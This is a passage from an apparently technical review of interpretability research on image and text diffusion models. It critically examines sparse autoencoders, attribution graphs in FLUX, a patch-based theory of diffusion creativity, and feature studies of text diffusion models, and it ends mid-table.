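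None of the nine rival methods subtracts the average difference between activations with and without the style at the same block. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the success comes from the autoencoder rather than a good choice of block. Replacing the style block with one that does nothing already removes almost all of the style. Newer methods still build on the approach, including *SAEmnesia* (2025), which trains the autoencoder with supervision, and *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026).

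### Layout early, style later

Tinaz and colleagues asked when each aspect of a picture becomes fixed. They divided generation into an early stage of about 20 steps, a middle stage of 20 and a final stage of 10. For each stage, they used a dictionary trained at one step in that stage.

The first experiment used the features active in the first step, when the input is still pure noise, to predict where each object in the prompt would end up. The predicted and actual regions overlapped by about 26% on average across 5,000 prompts. Predictions from later steps were better, but they had almost stopped improving by the middle of the process. The 26% overlap is modest, and some of it could come from the prompt alone, since a sky is usually at the top. Comparing each prediction with a picture made from the same prompt but different noise would show how much the features add beyond the prompt.

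The interventions are better evidence. Tinaz and colleagues tried to force each of ten objects into a chosen quarter of the picture by strengthening its features there and suppressing them elsewhere. Using 1,000 prompts, they also added features for a cartoon look, beach scenery and paintings across the whole picture.

| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Closer to the chosen style | Average rise in CLIP similarity | Change in the picture (LPIPS) |
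|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Chance is 25% for the quarters. For style, any rise in CLIP similarity, however small, counts as a success, so the average rise is more informative than the success rate. The average rise is about three times as large in the middle stage as in the others. Adding a style feature early rearranges the picture without giving it the style, and adding it late changes only fine texture.

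The strength setting for moving objects differed between stages, though. It was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the final one, so the lower setting could explain some of the failure to move objects in the middle stage. For style, the settings were similar, and Tinaz and colleagues saw the same pattern over a wide range of strengths. But each stage has its own dictionary, and they matched style features across stages by their object labels, so the early "cartoon" feature may not represent cartoons.

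Tinaz and colleagues think the early push has to be so strong because the U-Net's skip connections and the unprompted pass carry information around it. The skip connections seem the more likely cause, because guidance multiplies the change if it affects only the prompted pass.

Other results support the general order. In ordinary SD-XL, Surkov and colleagues found that style-block features start to have an effect at later steps than composition features. In one-step generation, they suggest a similar order across blocks, with composition first and style last. Cywiński and Deja could recognise objects earlier in denoising than styles from feature activity. But they recorded that activity in the unprompted pass, which receives information about the prompt only through the partly denoised picture. The prompted pass may therefore represent a style before it becomes visible in the unprompted one.

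### A nearly dead dictionary in FLUX

Shabalin and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream of FLUX.1 [schnell], a version of FLUX that can make an image in one step. At first, over 99% of the features were dead, meaning almost never active. The remaining features, fewer than 1,000, still explained more than 60% of the variance.

The dead features arose because a few dozen directions contain most of the variation in FLUX's stream, so an autoencoder can score well by describing only those directions. Shabalin and colleagues rescaled the activations so that every direction varied by the same amount, and the share of dead features fell below 30%. The rescaling assumes that small variations matter as much as large ones, which may not be true for the model's later layers.

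In the labelling test, the autoencoder's features scored higher than neurons. So did the entries of ITDA, a kind of dictionary that takes much less compute to build because it skips this training and uses selected real activation vectors as its directions. Shabalin and colleagues noticed by eye that ITDA's entries mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoder's features stood for objects such as hats and faces. The scores didn't show this difference, and they warn that automatic labelling may favour simple properties like colour.

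Steering worked only when the prompt already suited the feature. An anime feature changed the picture for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Surkov and colleagues also steered FLUX and report good results in examples, but they added the feature to the output of every layer from layer 18 onwards. Adding it repeatedly may prevent later layers from counteracting it, which makes steering more effective but reveals less about what a single layer's feature normally does.

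### Should the dictionary change with the step?

Separate dictionaries for each denoising step fit the activations at those steps, but feature 12 in one has no connection to feature 12 in another. A single dictionary avoids this problem and seems to work surprisingly well. The features that Surkov and colleagues learned from one-step generation still explained most of the variance throughout a 20-step run of ordinary SD-XL. Features also overlapped strongly between consecutive steps, though they could still change gradually from the first step to the last. Cywiński and Deja trained on 50-step runs and used the same features in 100-step runs.

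*TIDE* (2025) makes the dictionary depend on the step. It was built for diffusion transformers and tested on one called PixArt-α, where its features range from classes of object to three-dimensional structure and can serve for image editing and style transfer. Mazur and colleagues use the same idea for the transcoders they trained on FLUX. A small network turns the step into two lists of numbers, which adjust the activations before the dictionary reads them:

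adjusted x = x · (1 + scale) + shift

Suppose a feature should become active when one number in x is at least 2 above its usual value, which is 1 in noisy steps and 5 in clean ones. A fixed threshold of 3 works in the noisy steps, but in the clean ones the feature is active even at the usual value. Shifting the number by −4 in the clean steps corrects this.

Without this adjustment, Mazur and colleagues' transcoders for the text stream had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. This is the clearest evidence that the denoising step can matter, but it comes from text positions in FLUX, whereas fixed dictionaries have succeeded on image positions in U-Nets. An adjusted feature may also represent an outline at one step and fur at another, so researchers should check its label at several steps.

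### Does the model use these features itself?

Adding a direction and getting tiger stripes shows that later layers can turn that direction into stripes. To show that the model also relies on the direction to draw tigers, a researcher has to remove it while the model is drawing one and see the stripes disappear.

The evidence from removal is weaker than the evidence from addition. Deleting objects was the edit at which Surkov and colleagues' features had no advantage, and Shabalin and colleagues could remove only small details. Cywiński and Deja's results look much stronger, but their method goes well beyond removal. It replaces a feature's strength s with

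multiplier × (average strength on pictures with the concept) × s

If s is 3 and the average is 2, the multiplier of −1 used for styles gives a strength of −6, and the multiplier of −30 used for cats gives −180. Setting the strength to 0 would directly test whether the model needs the feature. Large negative values may work by pushing the activations to values from which the model can't draw a cat at all.

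Labels can also overstate how consistently a feature responds to a concept, because they are usually based on the pictures that activate the feature most. Surkov and colleagues tested this for the composition block, the only one for which GPT-4o's captions were satisfactory. For each feature, they generated pictures from the 100 prompts closest to its caption. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% for random prompts. The captions therefore help predict when features are active, but a feature labelled "sunglasses" that was inactive in 40% of pictures with sunglasses would not fully account for how the model represents them. Some of the inactive cases may be due to poor captions or to pictures that didn't follow the prompt.

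Some features may reflect the autoencoder more than the model. Tinaz and colleagues found features that are active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture shows. They suspect these arise because the autoencoder has to use a fixed number of features at every position, even when fewer would do.

Finally, the dictionaries leave much of the activity unexplained. With 20 active features per position, Tinaz and colleagues' autoencoders explained between 45% and 65% of the variance in the prompted pass. All three U-Net studies leave the unexplained remainder in place when they intervene. This protects the picture, but the remainder could be responsible for much of the image. A direct check would be to remove everything the dictionary explains and let the model continue with only the remainder. If a recognisable cat still appeared, the features would be missing something important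 about cats.

### Interpretable neurons and style neurons

Nanda asked in 2023 whether any neurons in diffusion models are clearly interpretable. Shabalin and colleagues found that some are. Several neurons in FLUX had exceptionally high labelling scores, and each was active on a connected area of the picture with a consistent meaning. Most neurons scored lower than features did. Nanda had feature visualisation in mind, whereas these results come from generated pictures that happened to activate the neurons strongly.

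Nobody in these studies found a neuron that responds to a phrase naming a style, but Cywiński and Deja found features that track styles closely. Strengthening one of these features while the model runs on an empty prompt produces pictures in that style, and a picture's style can be identified from the features even in the unprompted pass, where the phrase is absent. The features therefore seem to respond to how the picture looks, at least in a model trained on a fixed set of 50 styles. A unit that responds to the phrase itself is more likely to be in the text encoder or in FLUX's text stream, but these four studies trained their autoencoders only on image positions.

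## Can the steps of a diffusion model's computation be traced?

Sparse autoencoders find a diffusion model's features but not the links between them. Mazur and colleagues traced these links in FLUX.1 [schnell], which they ran with four denoising steps. Their method, DifFRACT, adapts the attribution graphs developed for language models.

The DifFRACT paper describes circuit-level analysis of diffusion transformers as unexplored, which is slightly too strong, because *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* had already found a circuit of attention heads that positions objects. DifFRACT links features instead of heads, and it works on a 12-billion-parameter model whose text and image streams influence each other.

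### A stand-in for part of FLUX

Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders on FLUX, one for the text stream and one for the image stream in each of the first 16 of its 19 double-stream blocks. Each has 49,152 features and takes the denoising step as an extra input. At the three depths tested, the transcoders were about as accurate as sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features, or slightly more accurate.

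The features change with depth. In block 6, many text features respond to particular phrases, such as "taking a photograph", and image features respond to edges and colours. In block 12, image features respond to cat eyes, hands holding things, reflections and the edges of shadows. By block 18, most of the text features the researchers examined respond to the marker at the end of the prompt, perhaps because attention has already moved the words' content to the image stream. The researchers chose these features with a score that favours sharp peaks of activity, so the rest of the dictionary may be harder to interpret.

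When the transcoders replaced all 32 layers at every step, the final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. The pictures kept their composition and style, but textures and small objects changed.

Tracing requires a closer match. For one prompt and one denoising step, the researchers run FLUX once, save its internal values and build a replacement model with three changes:

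1. Each feed-forward layer becomes its transcoder plus the error that the transcoder makes on this input.
2. Each attention layer keeps the attention weights from this run, but the values it moves can still change.
3. Each normalisation step keeps the scale it used in this run.

On this input, the replacement model gives the same output as FLUX apart from rounding. The saved errors make up for whatever the transcoders miss, so this match isn't evidence that the transcoders are accurate. The changes are meant to make the connections between features linear.

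### Splitting one feature's input

A graph starts from one target feature at one block, position and denoising step. The transcoder computes a number h for this feature, and the feature's strength is h if h is positive and 0 otherwise. Because the connections are linear, h splits exactly into a sum:

h = constant + contributions of earlier features + contributions of transcoder errors + contributions of the inputs

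The inputs are the text vectors and noisy latent patches that enter the first block. For an earlier feature,

contribution = its strength × the change in h per unit of strength

The second factor includes FLUX's gates and every path through the residual streams and the frozen attention. Attention connects the text and image streams, so a text feature at the word "cat" can contribute to an image feature on a patch of fur. One backward pass through the replacement model gives every source's contribution.

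As an example with invented numbers, suppose the prompt is "a white stop sign" and the target is an image feature for red. A text feature for stop signs has strength 6 and raises h by 0.5 per unit, so it contributes 3.0. A feature for white has strength 4 and lowers h by 0.4 per unit, so it contributes −1.6. The errors contribute 0.3, the inputs 0.2 and the constant −0.9, so h is 1.0 and the red feature is active. Without the stop-sign feature, h would be −2.0 and the red feature would be off.

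Mazur and colleagues split h instead of the feature's strength because h still carries information when the feature is inactive, so a graph can show what keeps the feature off.

### From ten thousand nodes to a readable graph

The software then treats the most influential sources as targets and repeats the calculation, using up to 1,000 backward passes. It groups the contributions of the remaining features into extra error nodes. The graphs for image targets are large, with a median of 10,356 nodes and 1.4 million links, because the same source can appear at many positions.

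Merging the positions leaves about 900 nodes. Merging can hide a feature that raises h at one position and lowers it at another, so the software also stores a map of where each feature is active.

To prune the graph, the software ranks the merged nodes by their influence on the target through all paths. If feature A supplies 50% of the total size of B's incoming contributions, and B supplies 40% of the target's, the path from A through B has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. The software keeps the smallest group of nodes that accounts for 80% of the influence in each stream, then the links that account for 98% of what remains. It also keeps all the error nodes. The pruned graphs for image targets have a median of 310 nodes and about 16,300 links. The researchers usually inspected only 50 to 100 of those nodes.

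Even with 310 nodes, the graph for an image feature leaves much of h without a readable explanation:

| Source of h, apart from the constant | Image targets | Text targets |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 46.1% | 84.1% |
| Error nodes | 30.1% | 3.5% |
| Inputs | 11.9% | 5.9% |
| Lost to thresholds and pruning | 11.9% | 6.5% |

Mazur and colleagues checked the graphs against the original FLUX by removing one feature at a time at a single position and measuring how other features' h values changed. They did this for the 30 most influential features in each of 86 graphs. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means there is no relation. They cite 0.72 from a similar test on a language model. The graphs are therefore useful for choosing which features to test, but individual links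 can be wrong.

One graph, including this check, took about 40 minutes to compute on an H100 processor. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same kind of frozen attention on text models, reports that a graph takes seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. These times aren't directly comparable, but the many image positions probably account for some of the difference.

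### The prompt contributes early and the picture later

Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features at each of the four denoising steps. They repeated this on FLUX.1 [dev], which takes 50 steps, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which takes 40, at matching noise levels. The table shows how much of the attribution in the graphs comes from the text stream, counting contributions by their size and ignoring their sign:

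| Weight of the noise in the latent | FLUX.1 [schnell] | FLUX.1 [dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| About 0.75 | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| About 0.5 | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| About 0.25 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

In FLUX.1 [schnell], most of the change happens between the first and second steps. The share of links that cross between the streams also falls, from 14.9% to 2.0%. All 20 features end with a lower text share than they start with, though the share falls at every step for only 13.

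Some of this is expected, because the latent is pure noise at the first step and image positions therefore have little to contribute. The text's share could also fall because the image's contributions grow, even if the text's own contribution doesn't shrink.

An intervention gives better evidence. The researchers multiplied the strengths of the text features for "cat" by −30, using 12 prompts with three seeds each. Doing this at the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the 36 pictures, while doing it at the last two steps removed it from none. Since even such a large change didn't remove the cat, it no longer depended on those text features by the third step. However, the sampler also has less opportunity to change the picture so late. Suppressing the image features for cats at the last two steps would show whether the cat could still be removed.

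These results support a qualified yes to Nanda's question of whether different circuits are active at different noise levels. An image feature gets its input mainly from the prompt when noise is high, and mainly from the partly formed picture later. Features also specialise by step to some extent. In block 6, the example features that respond to colours were most active in the first two steps, and those that respond to edges and lines were most active in the last two.

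But FLUX doesn't seem to need an entirely separate set of features for each noise level. In the image stream, transcoders that weren't given the step as an input did about as well as those that were, at both depths tested. One dictionary can therefore describe all four steps, even if the model uses its features differently from step to step. Counting the features shared by the graphs at two steps would answer Nanda's question more directly.

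The shift was weaker in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the text stream still supplied 36.1% of the attribution at the lowest noise level. Nearly half of that came from the prompt's text vectors without passing through any transcoder feature, a path that carried only about 1% of the attribution in the FLUX models. The model's different use of guidance could have contributed to these results, as could the position of block 12, which is about halfway through this model's double-stream blocks but nearly two-thirds of the way through FLUX's. Mazur and colleagues didn't repeat the cat intervention on this model.

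### A white stop sign drawn red

FLUX often fails to follow a prompt that gives an object an unusual colour. When prompted for a white stop sign, a black ladybird or a blue pomegranate, it usually draws a red one. In the graph for an image feature that responds to red, text features active on "stop sign" contribute positively and features for white contribute negatively. The positive contributions are larger, so the red feature stays active.

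Suppressing only this red feature fixed fewer than half of the pictures for each of the three prompts. When the researchers also suppressed three of the graph's text features, which link objects with red, at least 26 of 30 pictures per prompt had the requested colour.

Since suppressing four features might work better than suppressing one no matter which features they are, Mazur and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the three companions. They used eight prompts with 30 seeds each, and one person labelled the pictures without knowing which method had produced them:

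| How the researchers chose the three companions | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| No companions, red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt's words | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
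| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph's lead over co-activation, the next best method, is only 5.4 percentage points and is not statistically significant. It had a clearer advantage in destroying the object less often, in 13.8% of pictures compared with 21.7% for co-activation. But when a vision-language model labelled the same pictures, this 7.9-point gap shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer significant.

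The average also hides a large difference between prompts. The graph method destroyed the object in 33 of 240 pictures, and 30 of those came from a single prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate". On the other seven prompts, it destroyed the object in 3 of 210 pictures and produced the requested colour in 94%. Red may be part of how FLUX represents a strawberry, so that suppressing red also removes the fruit. Because there were only eight prompts, another like the strawberry one could reverse the comparison with co-activation.

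Also, the graph's features had already worked on three of the prompts. A fairer test would use only new objects and compare the methods prompt by prompt.

On the other two models, the vision-language model was the only judge. These figures cover only pictures that it judged red before the intervention:

| Model and method | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell], graph | 79.3% | 13.5% |
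| FLUX.1 [schnell], co-activation | 72.1% | 18.0% |
| FLUX.1 [dev], graph | 81.9% | 7.2% |
| FLUX.1 [dev], co-activation | 62.7% | 31.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, graph | 65.7% | 33.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, co-activation | 41.4% | 57.6% |

The graph's advantage was larger on both new models, so it is less likely to be a fluke of one dictionary. But in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using the graph still destroyed a third of the objects, so it is hardly usable as a correction there.

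### Features that a ranking by activity would miss

Researchers can find the features for a concept by looking for those most active on its name. They can also use a graph to find features that influence the concept without being active on its name.

For "a baseball bat on a table", Mazur and colleagues compared five features active on the words "baseball bat" with five that the graph linked to them, which respond to related words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing the first group replaced or removed the bat in 45.8% of pictures. Suppressing the second group kept the object's shape but turned it into a plain wooden stick in 87.5% of pictures, compared with 27.1% for the first group. The vision-language model's figure for the second group was only 37.5%, because it still classified many of the sticks as bats. The second group also had this effect more often by the model's count, but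 the size of the difference is uncertain.

In another graph, a text feature active on the word "dog" contributed negatively to cat features. The researchers suspected that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. Reversing this feature alone never produced a cat, and suppressing the dog features alone produced one in 2.8% of pictures. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of pictures.

The combined intervention also suppressed the dog features less strongly, multiplying them by −20 instead of −60. The weaker setting might have left more of an animal for the model to turn into a cat. Suppressing the dog features alone at −20 would show how much the other feature contributes.

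The graphs explained some of FLUX's mistakes less well. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", FLUX left out the cat in only 8.75% of pictures. One text feature responds to both "empty" and "without", but strengthening it and related features raised the figure only to 12.5%. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 pictures. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the text stream represents emptiness correctly but the information doesn't reach the image stream. A simpler possibility is that the feature represents emptiness in general and doesn't link "without" to the cat, while the word "cat" still causes the model to draw one.

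Counting fails in a different way. On prompts that asked for five objects, FLUX drew 5.31 on average. Strengthening the text features for "three", "four", "five" and "seven" changed the average to 4.33, 5.49, 6.44 and 8.05, respectively. Features for larger numbers produced more objects, but strengthening "five" pushed the average further above five. An image feature for multiple objects was about equally active for three apples and five apples, so it seems to represent "several" rather than an exact number.

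### Where the graphs stop

A graph explains how one feature received its input at one denoising step, but not how the model produced the whole picture. The researchers judge their interventions on the final picture, but the graphs don't model the blocks after the last traced one, which are three more double-stream blocks and 38 blocks that process text and image together. If a traced feature turns a stop sign red, much of the computation that produces the colour may happen in those later blocks.

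Because the attention weights are frozen, a graph also can't show why a patch of the sign attended to "white" or why it didn't attend more strongly. If FLUX attaches a colour to the wrong object, the mistake may be in those weights.

The case studies also came from an exploratory search, in which Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. That reduces the risk of reporting only successes, but the case studies still don't show how often an arbitrary feature would have a useful graph.

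Most of the interventions used only one or two strengths, all of them large. In the one fuller comparison, which strengthened "right" and suppressed "left", almost nothing moved at a strength of 3. At 10, the red object moved to the right half of the picture in 85% of cases, but 59 of 80 pictures were unrecognisable at 30. None of the ten blind experiments tested setting a feature's strength to zero.

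### Predicting the picture from the training data

Researchers can also explain a diffusion model's pictures without tracing its internal parts. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) derives a formula for the pictures and compares its predictions with the outputs of trained networks.

They first asked why diffusion models produce new pictures at all. The best possible noise predictor for a finite training set would only reproduce the training images. Its estimate of the clean image would be an average of the training images, weighted by how likely each was to have produced the noisy input. As the latent moved closer to one image, that image's weight would rise and pull the latent closer still, until the sampler produced a copy. Since real models do produce new pictures, something must prevent them from reaching this optimum.

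For convolutional networks, Kamb and Ganguli propose two limits. One is locality, which means that each output pixel depends only on nearby input pixels. The other is translational equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output in the same way, because the same filters apply everywhere. The best predictor under both limits compares the patch around each pixel with every patch of the same size in the training set:

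clean estimate at a pixel = sum of (weight × centre pixel of the training patch)

weight ∝ exp(−d² / (2(1 − A_t)))

As before, A_t is close to 1 when there is little noise. d is the distance between the noisy patch and the training patch after the training patch is multiplied by √A_t, and the weights sum to one. Suppose A_t = 0.5 and there are only two training patches, with squared distances of 1 and 3. Their weights are 88% and 12%. If the first has a white centre (1) and the second a black one (−1), the estimate for the centre is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. As the noise falls, the closest patch takes nearly all the weight.

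Different parts of the picture can converge to patches from different training images, so the result is a mosaic. Kamb and Ganguli give the example of a training set with one black image and one white image, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. From these two images, the formula can produce a huge number of new ones, because it allows any pattern in which each pixel matches the majority colour of the 3 × 3 patch around it.

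They trained two kinds of convolutional network, ResNets and U-Nets without attention, on four collections of small images. They gave each network and the formula the same starting noise. The only quantity they fitted to the trained networks was the patch size at each step, which shrinks as the noise falls. The median r² between predicted and actual images, where 1 is a perfect match, was about 0.9 or higher for every network and collection. The formula for a perfect predictor, which only copies training images, did far worse.

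For the U-Net trained on faces, the best fit came from a version without equivariance, in which each patch must come from the same place in a training image. This makes sense because eyes and mouths appear in similar places across the training images, and this U-Net can use the whole image, including its edges, to determine a pixel's position.

Models trained on pictures of clothes sometimes draw trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formula often produces the same error from the same noise. Late in denoising, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so part of the picture can turn into a leg without any information about how many legs there are elsewhere.

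The match is weaker for networks with attention, which can combine information from the whole picture. On a U-Net with attention that other researchers had trained, the local formula's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that copies training images. The network often produced a recognisable object, while the local formula produced a similar but incoherent mosaic. Attention seems to supply the coherence, but the theory doesn't explain how. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) addresses a broader problem and looks for a simpler theory that would represent the complexity of the training data with only a few parameters.

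### What each approach explains

Kamb and Ganguli's theory explains a whole picture in terms of the training data, including why the picture is new and why it may have an extra leg. An attribution graph can't explain either of these, because it starts from features that training has already produced and doesn't show which training images they came from.

But the theory describes what a network computes without describing how its layers do it. A ResNet and a U-Net can both match the formula while using different internal steps, and the formula doesn't identify which weights to change to remove the third leg. It also doesn't include a prompt, so it can't explain why "stop sign" outweighs "white". A graph identifies specific features involved in that conflict, and researchers can test them by intervening on them in a large commercial model.

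It isn't clear whether the theory's account of extra limbs applies to FLUX, where every image patch can attend to every other. Mazur and colleagues' graphs could help answer this, because they record the position of every source before merging. Researchers could measure the distance between the patch where a feature is active and the image patches that contribute to it, then compare these distances across denoising steps. If the distances shrink as the noise falls, FLUX may work mostly locally in its last steps.

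## Do these models need new methods or adapted ones?

Researchers have applied probes, patching, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs from language models to vision-language and diffusion models. Sometimes they changed hardly anything, and sometimes, as with FLUX, they rebuilt much of the procedure. Whether adaptation is enough depends partly on what counts as success, since a method can run on a new model but give less reliable results. Even reliable results may differ from those for language models.

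### How far adaptation has gone

Lin and colleagues surveyed research on CLIP-like models, prompt-token models and text-to-image diffusion models. They concluded that interpretability methods for language models extend to all three with moderate adjustments, particularly when researchers can treat visual and textual inputs similarly. This is possible in LLaVA but not in Flamingo, because Flamingo's image vectors never enter the residual stream.

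The main exception Lin and colleagues make is for visual vectors, which they think need dedicated methods to interpret in human terms. In February 2025, they also described extracting circuits from multimodal models as an open problem. Researchers have since built attribution graphs for Gemma and FLUX with transcoders, a tool from language-model research, which supports Lin and colleagues' general view. The work on Gemma also supports their exception, because naming features from images was the slowest part.

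Sharkey and colleagues treat transfer between architectures as an open question and point out that most research had covered only convolutional image models and two families of text model, BERT and GPT. They also separate the transfer of methods from the transfer of conclusions. Basu and colleagues found that causal tracing worked on Stable Diffusion but identified a different kind of layer than in language models, so anyone who had relied on the language-model conclusion would have searched the wrong layers.

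### Borrowing words for pictures

Some methods for reading visual vectors have no established counterpart in language-model research. *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* (Joseph, 2024) describes several that rely on CLIP. CLIP's training gives a picture and its caption similar vectors, so the vector for a phrase can label a direction inside the image encoder.

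TextSpan, a method by Gandelsman and colleagues, describes each attention head with a short list of phrases, without requiring labeled images. The researcher records a head's outputs on many images and computes text vectors for a large set of phrases. An algorithm picks the phrase whose vector explains the most variance in the outputs, then keeps adding phrases that explain more of the remaining variance.

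The method assumes that a head's outputs already lie in the space that images and captions share. Joseph cites evidence that this holds only from about layer 9 of a 12-layer encoder. Encoders trained on images alone, such as DINOv2, have no such space. A researcher can train a matching text encoder for them while keeping the image encoder fixed, or train a small adapter network that converts the encoder's vectors into CLIP's. The adapter takes less compute, but the labels then inherit CLIP's biases. Like a probe, an adapter may also pick up information that the model never uses.

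TextSpan could help with OpenFlamingo, which uses CLIP's image encoder, but only before the resampler mixes the encoder's vectors. An adapter that maps the resampler's 64 vectors to CLIP's space might roughly translate those too. This would still resemble the logit lens, which also compares an internal vector with a set of vectors that stand for words, so new and adapted methods are not sharply distinct.

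Joseph and her collaborators also had GPT-4o label neurons from the images that activated them, with poor results. One neuron was active on tree branches in the background, but GPT-4o described the faces of birds and a rabbit and the body of a dog. In another case, the active parts of the pictures were leaves, so they covered the frogs, but this often left too little context to make sense of the rest. Newer models may well do better.

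Generated images can also be unreliable tests of a feature's description. The images a diffusion model produced for a feature labelled "image of a ship" didn't resemble the network's training photographs. If such an image fails to activate the feature, the label may be wrong or the image may just be unusual.

### Should text come first?

Joseph doubts that language models deserve priority over other kinds of model. One objection is that interpretability has yet to prove its practical value even on text. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that it has produced few tools that people use to make leading AI systems safer. If the main obstacle is getting useful results anywhere, studying image models too adds work without removing that obstacle. A method that works well enough on text also has no obvious reason to fail on images, so an occasional check on images might be enough.

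Some questions are arguably easier to study in image models. Researchers can calculate the best possible prediction of the noise for a given training set, and Kamb and Ganguli's theory starts from that calculation. For language models, by contrast, nobody knows the ideal logits for the next word of a sentence. Image generators can also be smaller than language models with comparably impressive abilities, though FLUX is larger than many language models that researchers study.

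Text may also seem easier to understand than it is. Because language comes with ready-made concepts, researchers may look for those inside a model and dismiss whatever doesn't fit. Pictures contain much that people recognise but have no name for, such as a particular way light falls on cloth. Researchers working with images may therefore have to deal with unfamiliar features, which are harder to label and test because they have no names.

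The objection is reasonable as advice about how many people should work on images, but less convincing as a prediction that text methods will carry over once they are good enough. Even with better results on text, images would still enter Flamingo through its later cross-attention layers, which makes layer-by-layer patching harder.

### A diffusion model with a vocabulary

Chatbots and image generators differ in both what they produce and how they produce it. Text diffusion models let researchers study these differences separately, because they produce text like chatbots but generate it by repeated denoising, as image diffusion models do.

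The most studied kind uses missing words as its noise. In training, the software hides a random share t of the words in a passage, and the network predicts them from the rest:

loss = (1/t) × sum of the prediction errors at the hidden words

The factor 1/t compensates for having fewer hidden words when t is small. At t = 0.25, each hidden word counts four times as much as at t = 1. To write an answer, the model starts with a row of blanks and predicts a word for every blank at once. It keeps some of the predictions, blanks out the others and runs again. Each position can attend to words on both sides, whereas in an ordinary language model it can attend only to earlier ones.

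In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of each of four models: two diffusion language models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and two ordinary language models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. Each autoencoder had about 16,000 features and was trained on about 150 million tokens of text. For the diffusion models, they had to decide which positions to train on, so they trained one version on blanks and another on visible words.

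GPT-4o-mini labelled each feature based on the passages that activated it most, then used the label to predict which other passages would activate it. For a feature about the Internet of Things, 93% of its predictions were correct. For a feature described as responding to the letter "e", it predicted that all 14 test passages would activate the feature, but only four did.

Replacing a layer's activations with a reconstruction normally makes a language model's predictions worse, but Wang and colleagues found that it sometimes improved them in the early layers of both diffusion models. A perfect reconstruction would leave the predictions unchanged, so the improvement they present as a favourable result means that the autoencoder altered the computation, perhaps by removing something unhelpful. In LLaDA, the change generally shrank towards zero as they allowed more features to be active, which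 fits that reading.

They also steered the models by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream. In Dream they did this at all positions in each of 30 denoising steps. The score is

score = rise in the concept + 0.3 × relative fall in perplexity

Perplexity is a measure of how surprising the text is to a language model, so a fall usually means more fluent text. These are the scores with 80 active features:

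| Layer | Qwen | Dream, trained on visible words | Dream, trained on blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Dream scores higher than Qwen in every layer except 14, but the comparison isn't equal. Qwen receives the steering push once at each new word, while Dream receives it 30 times at each position. Dream's higher scores may come from the larger total push instead of better features. Repetitive text can also have low perplexity, so a drop in perplexity doesn't guarantee good writing. Steering Dream at only one step, then at five and at ten, would show how much the repeated pushes contribute.

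Another experiment tracked features from step to step while Dream worked on 800 school mathematics problems, filling in one word at each of 128 steps. It got 8% right when it filled the blanks in random order, and 56% or 59%, depending on the measure of confidence, when it started with the words it was most confident about. In the runs ordered by confidence, features at the blanks changed more at first and then settled, but in the deeper layers they kept changing even after the word was fixed.

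Wang and colleagues suggest that these patterns could help researchers design better orders. Three orders are too few to establish that, and the features might change more only because the confident runs produce more coherent text. The late changes still matter for interpretability, because a researcher who reads a feature at a finished word in Dream has to specify the step. In an ordinary language model, the vectors at a finished word stay the same while the model writes the rest.

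### When a language model becomes a diffusion model

Some text diffusion models are ordinary language models retrained to fill in blanks, so researchers can compare a model before and after retraining. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with Dream, and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA-7B. The second model in each pair was retrained from the first.

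Two of the four tasks depend mostly on earlier words: working out which of two people received something in a short story, and naming a year later than a given one. The other two depend on the whole sequence: Countdown, where the model combines numbers to reach a target, and filling in the missing middle of a passage.

For each model and task, they used gradients to estimate how much patching each connection between components would change the answer, and kept the 1,000 strongest connections. They also computed an average depth, weighting each layer by its share of the estimated effect. If 75% of the effect were in layer 2 and 25% in layer 20, the average depth would be 6.5.

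The table gives each figure before and after retraining. The numbers of shared connections follow from the overlap scores that Kong and colleagues report.

| Task | Models | Correct answers | Shared connections, out of 1,000 | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
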